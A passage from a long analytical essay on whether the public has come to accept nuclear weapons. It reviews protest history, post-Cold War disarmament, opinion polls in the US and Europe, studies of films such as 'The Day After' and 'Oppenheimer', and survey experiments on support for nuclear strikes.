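Meyer also identifies a difficulty for both sides. The conditions that lead people to protest, such as a failed treaty or an expensive new weapon, also give politicians reasons to change course, so a protest may not have caused the policy change that followed it. Interviews and memoirs help only a little, because leaders prefer to credit themselves. Meyer nevertheless concludes that the movements of the 1980s constrained governments, mainly by making aggressive policies harder to maintain and by promoting alternatives that officials later adopted. A comparison of marches and policies in the same year would miss effects that took years to appear.

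Historians still disagree about Reagan's motives. Some, including Paul Lettow, present him as a sincere nuclear abolitionist who needed no prompting. Maar replies that they neglect domestic politics and the movement that Reagan's build-up provoked. Both accounts could be partly right, since a president who hated nuclear weapons might still have needed political pressure to overrule advisers who did not. In October 1983, with European protest at its height, Reagan horrified Shultz by suggesting that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

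Wittner sometimes claims too much. His list of governments that shifted in response to anti-nuclear agitation includes South Africa, which built and dismantled its bombs in secret, and India, which halted its weapons work but tested bombs in 1998. He also credits protest with preventing nuclear war, and several American officials did say that fear of public outrage helped to rule out nuclear weapons in Vietnam. But History News Network's *What Has Prevented Nuclear War?*, which makes the same case, quotes Kenneth Adelman, the head of Reagan's arms control agency, as saying that he never heard anyone in the administration raise the possibility of using nuclear weapons. If nobody there was considering it, protesters can hardly have stopped it.

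The cases suggest that protest has had most influence where a government could yield without much loss of security. Moving tests underground allowed the weapons programmes to continue, and the United States could cancel some of its planned missiles while keeping thousands of others. Wittner also credits protest with helping to dissuade West Germany, Sweden and Switzerland from building a bomb. On his list, only South Africa gave up bombs it had already built, and because those bombs were secret, mass protest is an unlikely explanation.

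Concessions can even protect the arsenals, as Meyer argues, because they lead people to stop protesting. In April 1982, soon after a Freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began to say publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". This was a change of tone for an administration that had talked about winning one. But governments can say the same while they rebuild their arsenals, as the Shenzhen summit showed.

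### Why the cuts stopped short of abolition

In the early 1990s the rivalry that had defeated the abolition plan of 1946 almost disappeared. The United States withdrew most of its short-range missiles from Western Europe without waiting for a treaty. When the Soviet Union broke up, four of its republics had nuclear weapons on their territory, and all but Russia renounced them. The decline of the rivalry explains why such deep cuts became possible, but it does not explain so well why Washington and Moscow then kept thousands of warheads each, when they had less to fear from one another than at any point since 1945.

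Pelopidas, Taha and Vaughan (2024), in *How dawn turned into dusk*, argue that the answer lies in which events of those years people took as a guide to the future. They examined three:

- **Iraq** had pursued a bomb in secret, and its programme became the model of the danger to come.
- **The Soviet Union** had collapsed while holding the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Policymakers treated this as something that would not happen again, or that need not worry anyone. They might have concluded that no state is stable enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons for ever.
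- **South Africa** had dismantled its bombs. Its decision came to count as a success in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, when it could also have served as an example to the states that still had them.

Seen this way, the problem was always that a new country might acquire nuclear weapons, and existing arsenals dropped out of the discussion. This claim is more precise than nuclear eternity because it refers to specific events and years. It also does not require the public to have grown numb, since a fairly small number of officials and experts could have narrowed the options on their own.

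*Structure amid change* (Budjeryn, 2026) puts more weight on institutions that already existed. The NPT recognised one Soviet nuclear power, and Russia inherited that status. American and Soviet negotiators had built their arms control treaties around two comparable arsenals, and Russia preserved that parity. On this account, the rules that helped to disarm three other post-Soviet states also secured Russia's position as a nuclear power. Governments had written those rules to keep the number of nuclear powers small, not merely out of habit, and the rules worked as intended.

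These explanations are compatible, and they share a weakness. Governments that wanted to keep their weapons had good reason to favour interpretations and institutions that let them do so. To show that the framing had an effect of its own, historians would need to look for officials who seriously proposed abolition in those years and trace what defeated them. If colleagues weighed the idea and rejected it as dangerous, deterrence would be the better explanation. If hardly anyone thought to propose it, Pelopidas and his co-authors would have a strong case.

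Public pressure might have put abolition on the agenda, but by then the movement had shrunk. Many people probably thought, with some justification, that the danger had passed, and had not necessarily come to see the weapons as ordinary. Protest had declined in a similar way after 1963. Hostility between the great powers drives people to protest, but governments are then least willing to disarm. When relations improve and disarmament would be easiest, the protests fade. The 1987 treaty is a partial exception, because Gorbachev accepted an offer that protests had helped to extract a few years earlier.

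## What opinion surveys show

Most people never join a march, so the history of protest is weak evidence of whether the majority accepts nuclear weapons. Pollsters, however, have been surveying the public since 1945. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, chiefly surveys of American adults, and found that beliefs about nuclear war had barely changed in four decades. This finding fits poorly with the theory of habituation, which predicts that a danger will seem smaller as it becomes familiar.

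### Forty years of similar answers

In the early 1980s the average American thought nuclear war fairly unlikely within the next ten years. When interviewers asked about a whole lifetime, people in Pittsburgh put the chance at about one in three, and people in Chicago at about one in two. These answers can be consistent, because a person can think nuclear war unlikely in the next ten years and still see a substantial chance of one in their lifetime. If someone expects to live another forty years and thinks the risk is the same every year, a lifetime chance of one in three means a yearly risk of about 1 percent and a ten-year risk of about 10 percent. A lifetime chance of one in two means a ten-year risk of about 16 percent.

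The share of Americans who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in 1983. In the early 1950s, 68 percent believed that the armed forces would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage, but this belief later disappeared. People became more pessimistic about their chances as the weapons became more familiar, and they were probably right, since the arsenals had become far more destructive.

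One comparison does suggest that people grew used to the nuclear threat. In a study published in 1954, people put the chance of another world war at about even, somewhat higher than later estimates, and most of them assumed it would be nuclear. But the 1954 question was worded differently from later ones, and the Korean War had only just ended.

In one study, 77 percent supported a freeze on nuclear arms if both superpowers took part, with little difference by sex, age, income or education. But most people did not want the United States to freeze alone. Most Americans had never written a letter on the subject, joined an organisation, given money or signed a petition.

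### Lost attention rather than lost fear

When asked about nuclear war, Americans described total destruction and said that the thought of it brought fear, terror and worry, but that they seldom thought about it. This suggests that the public is quiet about nuclear war because people rarely think about it, not because they have stopped fearing it. People who had lost their fear should describe a smaller danger when asked.

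Attention rose at moments such as the Cuban missile crisis and the arms build-up of the early 1980s, when both magazine coverage and the number of surveys increased. Between those moments, Boyer's figures show war dropping off the list of urgent problems. Steady beliefs and shifting attention fit a loss of salience much better than a loss of fear.

However, an interviewer's question brings the subject to mind, so surveys record what people think once they are reminded of it. The way people answered could also lend some support to Lifton's idea of psychic numbing. In Fiske's telephone survey, people's images of nuclear war were abstract about twice as often as they were concrete, and featured ruined buildings more than the dead and injured. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, talk almost entirely about human suffering. Psychic numbing might explain this difference, but so might inexperience,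 since people tend to speak vaguely about things they have never seen.

Some therapists reported patients with a deep dread of nuclear war, but people who seek out a therapist known for peace activism are not typical. Fiske thought that only long interviews with a representative sample, which nobody had conducted, could show whether the dread was widespread.

People can also be calm for different reasons. One group of researchers distinguished "romanticists", who trusted human goodness to prevent nuclear war, from "altruistic fatalists", who thought war quite possible and impossible to prevent, and who meanwhile tried to do some good. Both reported little anxiety. A pollster who measured only worry would group them together, although the first group needs convincing that the danger is real and the second needs convincing that anyone can reduce it.

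### Activists, survivalists and everyone else

Two small minorities did act. Antinuclear activists, in these studies, included people who had only written to Congress and donated a little money. Survivalists built shelters, stored food and planned how to evacuate their families. The psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared the two groups in 1983, and the findings below come from their work and other studies in Fiske's review.

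| | Activists | Survivalists | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can citizens prevent nuclear war? | Yes | No | No |
| Could they survive it? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the issue stay on their minds? | Yes | Probably | No |
| What do they do? | Campaign | Prepare | Nothing |

Survivalists and activists, both minorities, each worked on the part of the problem they thought they could change, while the majority saw nothing they could change. Survivalists thought nuclear war was relatively likely but reported little worry, and they held historical forces responsible for it. Activists blamed governments for the danger and thought citizens had a duty to reduce it.

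The activists' opinions about nuclear weapons were only somewhat stronger than everyone else's. They differed more in their political efficacy and in how much they thought about the issue, typically several minutes a day. This matters for the second and third links of the normalisation argument. If activists and non-activists hold much the same opinions, a campaign could change many minds without producing mass protests, and protest could collapse without anyone coming to approve of nuclear weapons.

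Confidence may lead people to campaign, but campaigning may also give them confidence, especially among friends who admire what they are doing. Activists reported more encouragement from family, friends and people they looked up to. Many of the studies were also small, local or unpublished.

### When doing nothing makes sense

Fiske began her review with a friend who had cancer and about a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend believed she could not change the odds, seldom worried and carried on with her normal life. Some people called her brave, while others thought she was denying reality. Fiske argued that observers face the same choice when they describe a public that carries on under the threat of nuclear war, and that specialists too readily call it denial.

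Fiske attributed this partly to false consensus, the tendency to assume that other people share one's own attitudes. Specialists who find nuclear war urgent may wrongly conclude that calm people are suppressing the same alarm. She addressed the warning to specialists at a symposium on the medical effects of nuclear war, but it applies equally to Lifton and to most people who write about normalisation.

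Fiske argued that inaction is not irrational if citizens cannot affect the chance of nuclear war, however terrible the war would be. She thought that nobody knew whether they could, and that evidence could not settle the question.

That last claim is too strong. The records of the test-ban campaign show officials giving way to public pressure, even if one extra marcher made almost no difference. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) found that public opinion influences what political elites think about using nuclear weapons, though less when they are considering retaliation for a nuclear attack. Their study is about use, so it doesn't show whether elites would listen to a public that wanted abolition. Still, the majority may have been too pessimistic about what organised citizens can do.

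### Large majorities for abolition

Germany is a good place to examine support for abolition, because pollsters have asked about it often and American nuclear bombs are stationed there. Onderco's *German Public Opinion on Nuclear Weapons* collects polls taken before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2007, 95 percent of Germans supported eliminating all nuclear weapons through an enforceable agreement. In 2016, 93 percent wanted international law to prohibit them. In 2021, 80 percent wanted Germany to sign the TPNW and 82 percent wanted the American bombs removed.

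Campaign groups commissioned most of these polls, and some of the questions were leading. FAS's *NATO Nuclear Policy at Odds with Public Opinion* reports a Greenpeace poll that asked Europeans whether they wanted a Europe free of nuclear weapons, without mentioning any drawbacks. Almost 70 percent in the countries that host American bombs said yes.

In 2019 the Körber-Stiftung, a German foundation, asked whether Germany should give up "nuclear protection", and only 31 percent agreed. Onderco treats this result with caution in his chapter because the term was unusual. He took it more seriously in *How Germans Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*, a War on the Rocks article he wrote with Liviu Horovitz, a researcher at a Berlin institute. They used the figure as a sign that Germans disliked the weapons but were not ready to accept less security. Both readings are fair, because "protection"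 and "free" are both loaded words.

British survey answers show that people can support both abolition and deterrence. In a survey by Lauren Sukin, Luis Rodriguez and Stephen Herzog, 71 percent of British respondents supported the TPNW and 74 percent said that using nuclear weapons could never be morally justified. Yet 72 percent would want to support US use of nuclear weapons if an enemy made a nuclear attack on an ally. If the same people answered the last two questions, at least 46 percent agreed with both (74 + 72 − 100). Some of them may want retaliation even though they think it would be wrong, while others may never have had a reason to compare their answers.

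A poll of more than 10,000 people across the then 28 EU member states addressed normalisation more directly. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *The next generation(s) Europeans facing nuclear weapons* used it to test three common assumptions about citizens under 30, none of which held up: that they were forgetting the danger, that they had become indifferent, and that the absence of mass protest meant they tacitly supported nuclear policy.

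### What the invasion of Ukraine changed

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made nuclear danger vivid again. Russia repeatedly hinted that it might use nuclear weapons if the West intervened. If support for abolition had been held back because people were used to nuclear weapons, it should have grown then.

*Hawks in the making* (Onderco, Smetana and Etienne, 2023) surveyed the same group of Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022. By the second survey, respondents had become much more favourable to nuclear deterrence, more willing to see nuclear weapons used and less keen on withdrawing American bombs. Because the same people were questioned both times, these results show that individuals changed their answers, whereas two ordinary polls may differ because they reached different people.

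A third round of questions, in May 2023, showed which of these changes lasted in Germany.

| Share of German respondents who agreed | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| American bombs in Germany deter nuclear attacks on NATO | 42% | 62% |
| They deter non-nuclear attacks on NATO | 45% | 64% |
| The bombs should go as part of a US-Russian arms control deal | 67% | 63% |

Belief in deterrence among Germans rose by about 20 points, while support for a negotiated withdrawal hardly moved. Support for unconditional withdrawal fell by 19 points between 2020 and 2022, then rose by 9. The researchers also asked about four ways NATO might use nuclear weapons in a war over the Baltic states, and approval of each was at most six points higher in 2023 than in 2020. Germans had become more willing to accept the possession of nuclear weapons but not much more willing to accept their use, a combination that the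 nuclear taboo makes possible.

Russians do not seem to have become more willing to use nuclear weapons either, despite their government's threats. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* describes a survey experiment in which Russian public support for using them against NATO countries stayed stable after the invasion. Years of official talk about using nuclear weapons had not made their use look normal, and Eisenhower's campaign in the 1950s had similarly failed.

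The size and speed of the German shift also suggest a judgement about security more than habit, because acceptance rose when the threat did. Among people over 65, support for unconditional withdrawal fell from 60 to 39 percent, although they had lived with the bomb longest. However, a panel survey cannot prove what caused the change, and some of the recovery by 2023 may only reflect the shock wearing off.

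### From an American umbrella to a European one

Horovitz and Onderco expected German opinion to drift back towards disarmament as the war received less attention. They assumed that the war had strengthened America's position as Europe's protector, but Donald Trump's return to the presidency soon put that in doubt. In spring 2025, the German armed forces' research centre found that the share of Germans who agreed that the United States was a reliable partner had fallen by 28 points. Yet Timo Graf, a researcher at the centre, told Urbancik (2026) in *Turning point* that about 46 percent of Germans still wanted to keep American nuclear weapons in the country as a deterrent against Russia, slightly more than before.

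YouGov's *Western Europeans reluctant to develop nuclear arsenals* found much less support that same spring with a different question. Only 19 to 29 percent of people in the western European countries it surveyed approved of having American nuclear weapons stationed there. The Miami Herald reported that 59 percent of Germans were opposed. The armed forces' question mentioned deterring Russia, which may explain much of the gap. The gap is at least 17 points, nearly as large as the change in belief in deterrence that the panel recorded after the invasion, so comparing polls with different wording is not a reliable way to measure a trend.

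Support for a European replacement was stronger. Defense News' *Most Germans want Europe to have its own nuclear umbrella, poll finds* (2025) reported that 64 percent of Germans backed one in June 2025. By November, 75 percent supported efforts to bring Germany under French and British protection, according to an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW of the deterrence talks France and Germany had opened in August. Across 12 countries, 54 percent favoured a European deterrent independent of the United States, according to EU Reporter (2025).

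This support has lasted into 2026. In *Home Alone*, Kobzová and Zerka (2026) analysed a European Council on Foreign Relations poll, commissioned that May, of 19,481 people in 15 European countries. Europeans generally favoured an independent deterrent, and Danes and Italians were becoming more favourable to the idea. Britons, who had once firmly opposed sharing their nuclear arsenal with the rest of Europe, were evenly split. Only 11 percent of respondents regarded the United States as an ally, half the share in November 2024.

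Support for keeping nuclear weapons is higher than support for acquiring them. YouGov found that only 28 to 37 percent of Danes, Germans, Italians, Spaniards and Swedes wanted their own country to build nuclear weapons, while 64 percent of people in France and 55 percent in Britain wanted to keep their country's existing arsenal. British support for renewing Trident also rose, from about 35 percent before the invasion to about 45 percent after it. The difference between countries with and without nuclear weapons is consistent with normalisation, since people tend to accept what their country already has. It is also consistent with caution, because acquiring a bomb would break the NPT and alarm neighbouring countries, while keeping one requires no new decision from the public.

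Fear of war and support for nuclear weapons also seem to go together across countries. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *In the face of war and Trump* (2025) found that in March 2025 more than seven in ten Poles saw a high risk of armed conflict on European Union territory, while Italians were almost evenly divided. Brussels Signal's *Most Poles want country to host nuclear weapons, new survey shows* (2025) reported that 53 percent of Poles supported hosting nuclear weapons and 28 percent opposed it. In Italy, which already hosts American bombs, 63 percent opposed their presence. A comparison of two countries based on different questions proves little, but the pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if fear led directly to support for abolition.

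### Why alarm favoured deterrence

Fiske's account of salience partly explains the European shift. She argued that people's existing leanings grow stronger when an issue comes to mind more often, so the same alarm could lead one American to a peace group and another to a fallout shelter. Chatham House, a London research institute, similarly concludes that greater public attention sometimes raises demand for arms control and sometimes makes nuclear weapons more popular, as it did after the invasion of Ukraine.

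But Germans had leaned heavily against nuclear weapons, so greater attention alone should have made them more hostile. One explanation is that the earlier polls were a poor measure of their views. Germans could safely reject nuclear weapons while American protection seemed certain and Russia seemed harmless. After the invasion, many of them had to weigh that opposition against their security for the first time in years. If so, the majorities for abolition over previous decades reflected a preference that had not been tested against a serious threat.

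People may also have learned a new argument, the case for nuclear deterrence. Horovitz and Onderco observe that before 2022 few German politicians or officials would defend deterrence in public, so its critics dominated the discussion. After the invasion, its supporters got much more airtime, and the government bought aircraft to carry the American bombs. Like the frames in the British press, this shift in the debate may have influenced what people concluded from events, so the effect of fear alone is hard to isolate in the years since 2022.

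Even so, the result is a serious problem for campaigners who expect alarm to build support for abolition. When the danger became vivid, European opinion moved towards nuclear protection. Moscow's role as the source of the threats probably affected opinion as well as protest. The European pattern may not hold elsewhere. South Koreans live beside a hostile nuclear-armed state, and some scholars now argue openly that South Korea should build a bomb. In Japan, the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki may turn opinion against nuclear weapons.

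### What the polls leave unmeasured

Supporting deterrence in a survey commits a respondent to as little as supporting abolition does. Someone who favours a European deterrent does not have to pay for it or decide who would give the order to fire. When Kobzová and Zerka's respondents had to choose between defence and other public spending, more opposed putting defence first than supported it, and majorities in Germany, Italy and Spain were opposed.

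None of these surveys measures normalisation itself, because none distinguishes people who have thought about nuclear weapons and accept them from people who are simply used to them. To do that, researchers would have to ask the same people over several years how often they think about nuclear weapons, whether they can imagine a world without them, and why they accept or reject them. They would then have to record who joined a campaign or changed their vote. The German panel followed individuals, but its questions covered deterrence, use and withdrawal, so it cannot show whether anyone had come to see the weapons as permanent.

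The German polls provide evidence about the last two links of the argument, between public opinion and policy. Polls from 2005 to 2021 repeatedly found that most Germans wanted the American bombs removed, but the bombs stayed. Onderco gives several reasons. Governments answer to allies as well as to voters, officials make most nuclear decisions out of public view, and nuclear weapons do not decide elections. Ministers can also make small gestures, as Germany did when it attended TPNW meetings as an observer without joining the treaty.

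Onderco adds that the recent rise in support may influence policy even after the mood that produced it has passed. Once a crisis is over, governments can still cite the views the public held during it as a reason not to change policy. The aircraft that Germany ordered in 2022 will keep it able to carry American nuclear bombs for decades, regardless of how public opinion changes.

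## What experiments on nuclear attitudes show

The German panel showed that people had changed their minds about nuclear weapons, but it could not isolate the cause, as an experiment can. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups, show one group something the other does not see, and ask both the same questions. Because the groups are random, a large difference in their answers almost certainly comes from what one group saw.

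According to the normalisation argument, people tolerate nuclear weapons because the danger has become remote and routine. If so, making the danger vivid should increase opposition, which experiments can test. Film-makers have been trying to make it vivid since the 1950s, and social scientists have measured the effects of some of their films.

### "The Day After"

In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a Soviet nuclear attack on Kansas City. More than 80 million people watched. Officials, news magazines and campaigners on both sides had argued about the film beforehand, and dozens of researchers set out to measure its effects. Fiske drew on their work more than on any other source in her review.

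The clearest effect was that, after the broadcast, people said they thought about nuclear war more and put it out of their minds less. The effect faded after several weeks. It also appeared among people who had not watched the film, which suggests that the publicity mattered more than the film.

People's images of nuclear war, already bleak, became bleaker. They expected less food, worse medical care, more disorder and fewer survivors, and were more doubtful that the country could rebuild. Some studies also found more worry and hopelessness. But researchers found no measurable change in policy preferences, including attitudes to arms control and defence spending, whether they questioned students or national samples, minutes or months later.

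Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, described random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. To see what people did, they also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. They found no new movement against nuclear weapons. The one surprise was that the film helped President Reagan, which they attributed to people rallying round the flag. Because the people interviewed before the film had already been exposed to the publicity, the comparison would miss any change that the publicity had caused.

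Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, avoided part of this problem by surveying households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. People felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war after the broadcast, whereas Fiske's review had reported no change in political efficacy. Yet they were also more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activity, especially if they had watched the film. The greater salience of nuclear war may have outweighed their loss of confidence, or they may have done little to act on their intentions. Fiske found that some people did contact antinuclear groups, but mainly to ask for information.

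A 1970 study of the effect of *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a film about the two atomic bombings, had produced much the same results. The film made people more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but it did not change their policy preferences. 1970 fell in a quiet period, while protest peaked in 1983. If habit had kept opinions fixed, a shocking film should have had different effects in such different years.

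### Why shock left opinions alone

In Fiske's account, attention strengthens the views people already hold. Someone who dwells on a subject develops more definite thoughts and stronger feelings about it, and becomes more likely to act on them. Reagan's gain fits this account if many viewers already trusted him to protect them.

Most Americans already supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, so extra attention should have increased that support, but it did not. Fiske replied that support was already too high to rise much. She added that the film did not discuss policy, and that people's political views come more from their social groups, lifelong values and major events than from television.

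Comparing averages may also have hidden a change. Suppose two people place themselves at 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale of support for arms control, then move to 1 and 7 after seeing a film. The average is still 4, although each has moved two points. To test Fiske's account properly, researchers would need to check whether the answers had spread out.

Campaigners can expect a shock to hold people's attention for a few weeks but leave their opinions mostly unchanged. Fiske advised pairing frightening messages with an action that ordinary people could take and would expect to work. She also recommended frequent public events, because the effect of each one soon fades.

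Some later research on slogans supports this. According to the Consistent Life Network's *Persuading People to Act against the Nuclear Threat*, survey respondents' favourite antinuclear slogan was "We've Come So Far, We Can Finish the Job". Several focus group members said that the fall from 70,000 warheads to about 12,000 gave them hope of further cuts. A hopeful slogan might therefore raise efficacy more than a frightening film, though people who like a slogan may not join a campaign.

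### "Oppenheimer" and "A House of Dynamite"

Many campaigners hoped that Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer* would revive public interest in disarmament when it was released in 2023. Etienne and co-authors tested this in Italy, where the United States stations nuclear bombs. They used a survey of 1,003 people from April 2023, before the film came out, and another of 1,095 people from September, 214 of whom had seen it.

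Viewers had chosen to see the film, and they were younger, better educated and more often male than other Italians. The researchers therefore estimated each person's chance of having seen it from traits such as age, education and politics, and compared viewers with similar people who had not. Viewers were 4 to 8 percent more supportive of arms control negotiations, but no more supportive of removing the American bombs and no more opposed to the spread or use of nuclear weapons.

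Even the effect on arms control is uncertain. When the researchers added the April survey and tried 90 versions of the analysis, the effect was statistically significant in 51. They also found differences between people who planned to see the film and people who did not, before either group had seen it. Publicity may have caused those differences, as it seems to have done in 1983, or the method may not have fully removed pre-existing differences between the groups.

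The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, commissioned a test of the trailer for *A House of Dynamite*, Kathryn Bigelow's 2025 film about a single missile of unknown origin heading for the United States. In the test, 1,000 Americans watched the two-minute trailer and 1,000 watched something unrelated. Kimball (2025), in *Film Perspective*, reported that those who saw the trailer were more likely than the other group to want a world without nuclear weapons (75.6 percent did) and less likely to say that the weapons keep people safe (44.9 percent did).

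Kimball did not give the figures for the comparison group, so the effect could be large or tiny. He expected the full film to have a stronger effect, but the experience of 1983 gives little reason to assume so. A viewer can also draw the opposite policy conclusion from the same scene, in which American interceptors fail to stop the missile. Manning writes in *Don't Get the Wrong Takeaway From A House of Dynamite* that when he described this to his sister, she asked why the country did not spend more on missile defence. This is one person's reaction, but Reagan's shield had won support from frightened people in the same way.

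### How many people would use the bomb?

Other experiments have tested whether the use of nuclear weapons has been normalised. Political scientists describe an imaginary war, vary one or two details, and ask people whether they would prefer a nuclear strike. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) concluded that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear use. Respondents' answers depended mostly on how useful the weapons would be, which is not how people usually treat something taboo.

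Sagan and Valentino later worked with Janina Dill on a version for the United States, Britain, France and Israel. As *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) describes it, respondents read a mock newspaper article about terrorists in Libya preparing a chemical attack that would kill about 3,000 people in Washington, London, Paris or Tel Aviv. A conventional strike has a 45 percent chance of destroying the target, and a nuclear strike 90 percent. Either would cause 2,700 casualties.

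The expected number of deaths from the terrorist attack is 1,650 (0.55 × 3,000) with the conventional strike and 300 (0.10 × 3,000) with the nuclear strike. Someone who only counts deaths should therefore choose the nuclear strike, so anyone who refuses it must object to the weapon itself or fear consequences that the article leaves out. The French were about as willing as Americans to use nuclear weapons, and the Israelis were at least as willing.

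Many people accept nuclear strikes by other countries. Schwartz (2024) quotes a prediction in a 1950 American policy document that the public at home would rally behind a nuclear war, while many people in allied countries would doubt that it was just. In experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, he varied only which country fired. Between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use by a foreign country, and respondents were no less supportive of a strike by an ally or partner than of one by their own government. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to consider retaliation.

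Ordinary polls produce very different results from the experiments. When Battistelli and Farruggia surveyed 802 Italians in January 2025, 81 percent said nuclear weapons were fundamentally different from conventional ones and that using them was always wrong. Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland have pointed to a similar conflict between experiments and polls in France, Britain and the United States.

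Critics argue that the scenarios inflate support for nuclear strikes. The mock article's headline reported military leaders as saying that a nuclear strike would double the chance of success, which is a strong hint because many respondents trust military leaders. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that fictional scenarios remove the real political stakes and context. Sagan and Valentino answer that a prohibition matters only under pressure, so a test should apply it. They also think that real wars arouse much stronger emotions than a news story on a screen, which would make their figures too low.

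Battistelli and Farruggia try to reconcile the results by arguing that polls capture detached opinions, while scenarios capture more emotional attitudes. Many people may instead have no settled view about nuclear use and form one from the information in front of them. If so, neither 81 percent opposition nor 50 percent support reliably predicts how the public would react in a war.

### Slovic's numbing and Lifton's

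In 2017 Sagan and Valentino published the most influential of these scenarios, a modern version of the choice that President Truman faced in 1945. In it, the United States is fighting a ground war against Iran that it will eventually win, but 20,000 American soldiers will die. It could end the war sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Slovic and Lin (2020), in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, report that almost 60 percent of Americans prioritized US troops and war aims, even when that meant deliberately killing millions of civilians.

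Slovic explains such answers partly by what he calls psychic numbing. People care intensely about one person in danger, but each additional person adds less to their concern, and with very large numbers their concern may even shrink. If every life has the same value, 2 million deaths are 20 times as bad as 100,000. But if concern grew with the square root of the number of deaths, for example, 2 million deaths would feel only about 4.5 times as bad (√20 ≈ 4.47).

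Lifton used the same term for the suppression of an unbearable dread. Slovic describes a limit on how well feelings can register large numbers, without supposing any hidden dread. The limit applies equally to deaths from famine, genocide and nuclear war. Lifton's remedy was to help people face their fear, while Slovic's is to make them deliberate slowly and keep individual victims in view.

Slovic and Lin recall a 1981 proposal that would have taken this to an extreme. Roger Fisher, a negotiation expert, suggested placing the nuclear launch code near a volunteer's heart, so that the president would have to kill one person before killing millions. One objection was that the president might then never respond to an attack.

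Slovic's numbing also does not require familiarity with nuclear weapons. Slovic and Lin find it in the American firebombing of Japanese cities before Hiroshima. Someone new to the subject should be as numb to large death tolls as someone who has lived with nuclear weapons for decades, so strong evidence of this numbing would not be evidence of normalisation.

One of their examples may involve routine as well as numbing. The expected death toll from America's nuclear war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. The military analyst Daniel Ellsberg, whom they quote, said that nobody had decided that so many more deaths were necessary. Planners had assumed that hydrogen bombs would replace atomic bombs against the same growing list of targets. This established planning routine explains why the expected toll rose, though numbing could explain why planners carried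 on despite it.

### How a worse option makes a nuclear strike acceptable

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026) repeated the Iran scenario in an online survey of 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024. They varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued. One version gave no figure, and the others gave figures from 100 to 40,000. Half the respondents could choose a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and the other half could choose one that would kill 2 million. Later in the survey, everyone chose again with both strikes available.

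| Share preferring a nuclear strike | Group first offered the 100,000-death strike | Group first offered the 2-million-death strike |
|---|---|---|
| No American deaths mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 American deaths expected | 50.0% | 35.9% |
| All versions, first choice | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| All versions, with both strikes available | 32.2% | 40.0% |

Multiplying the Iranian deaths by 20 reduced overall support by only four points, which fits Slovic's theory. Support depended much more on American losses. Even when the ground war would kill only 100 Americans, more than a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike.

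The researchers also tested numbing more directly by holding the number of soldiers saved at 8,000. Fewer people supported a strike that cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than one that cut them from 8,000 to zero. This fits the idea that lives seem to lose value when the total loss is larger. But cutting deaths to zero may have an appeal of its own.

The most worrying result is in the last row of the table. Among people who had first seen only the 2-million-death strike, adding a less deadly option raised total support for nuclear use from 27.6 to 40 percent. Nearly one in five of those who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike. One of them wrote, "I hate that I'm thinking this way", and compared the smaller death toll to a bargain. A few dozen people instead stopped supporting nuclear strikes after seeing the two death tolls together.

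Support for nuclear strikes also varied with respondents' views on punishment, party and sex. The researchers counted how many of eight views they considered punitive each person held, such as support for the death penalty. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to choose the 100,000-death strike (43.5 percent compared with 20.6 percent), but about 47 percent of the most punitive people in each party chose it. Women were more willing than men to use nuclear weapons when the article gave a figure for American deaths, and less willing when it did not.

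These findings weaken the claim that acceptance of nuclear use depends on decades of habituation, because it can rise by 12 points within a single sitting. They also provide no evidence that acceptance has been growing. Support for killing 2 million civilians was well below the almost 60 percent found in the 2017 study, even with twice as many American soldiers at risk. However, the two studies recruited people differently, and the 2017 figure measured approval of a strike, which is easier to give than a preference for one.

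These experiments raise a concern about governments, because military planners normally give leaders a range of options. Slovic and colleagues warn that including an extreme option could make a smaller nuclear strike look moderate. But they tested members of the public at home, and a president with advisers might respond differently.

### Arguments that survive a reply

In most of these studies people hear one side, but in a real crisis they would hear several. Sagan and Valentino therefore ran an experiment, published in 2025, in which Americans read arguments both for and against nuclear use. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from the Stanford centre that Sagan co-directs, reports that most messages had small effects and that counterarguments largely cancelled them out. Legal and moral appeals did little.

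One argument reduced support for nuclear use and kept it lower after a rebuttal. The argument was that an American strike might encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This is a warning about the normalisation of nuclear use, and it appeals to self-interest. Schelling had seen a similar danger in industrial nuclear explosions.

The finding also helps explain why support was so high in the earlier scenarios, which listed the immediate deaths on each side but left out what might happen in later wars. But the precedent argument is about using nuclear weapons, rather than having them, so it does not obviously help the case for abolition.

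### Messages about the ban treaty and nuclear winter

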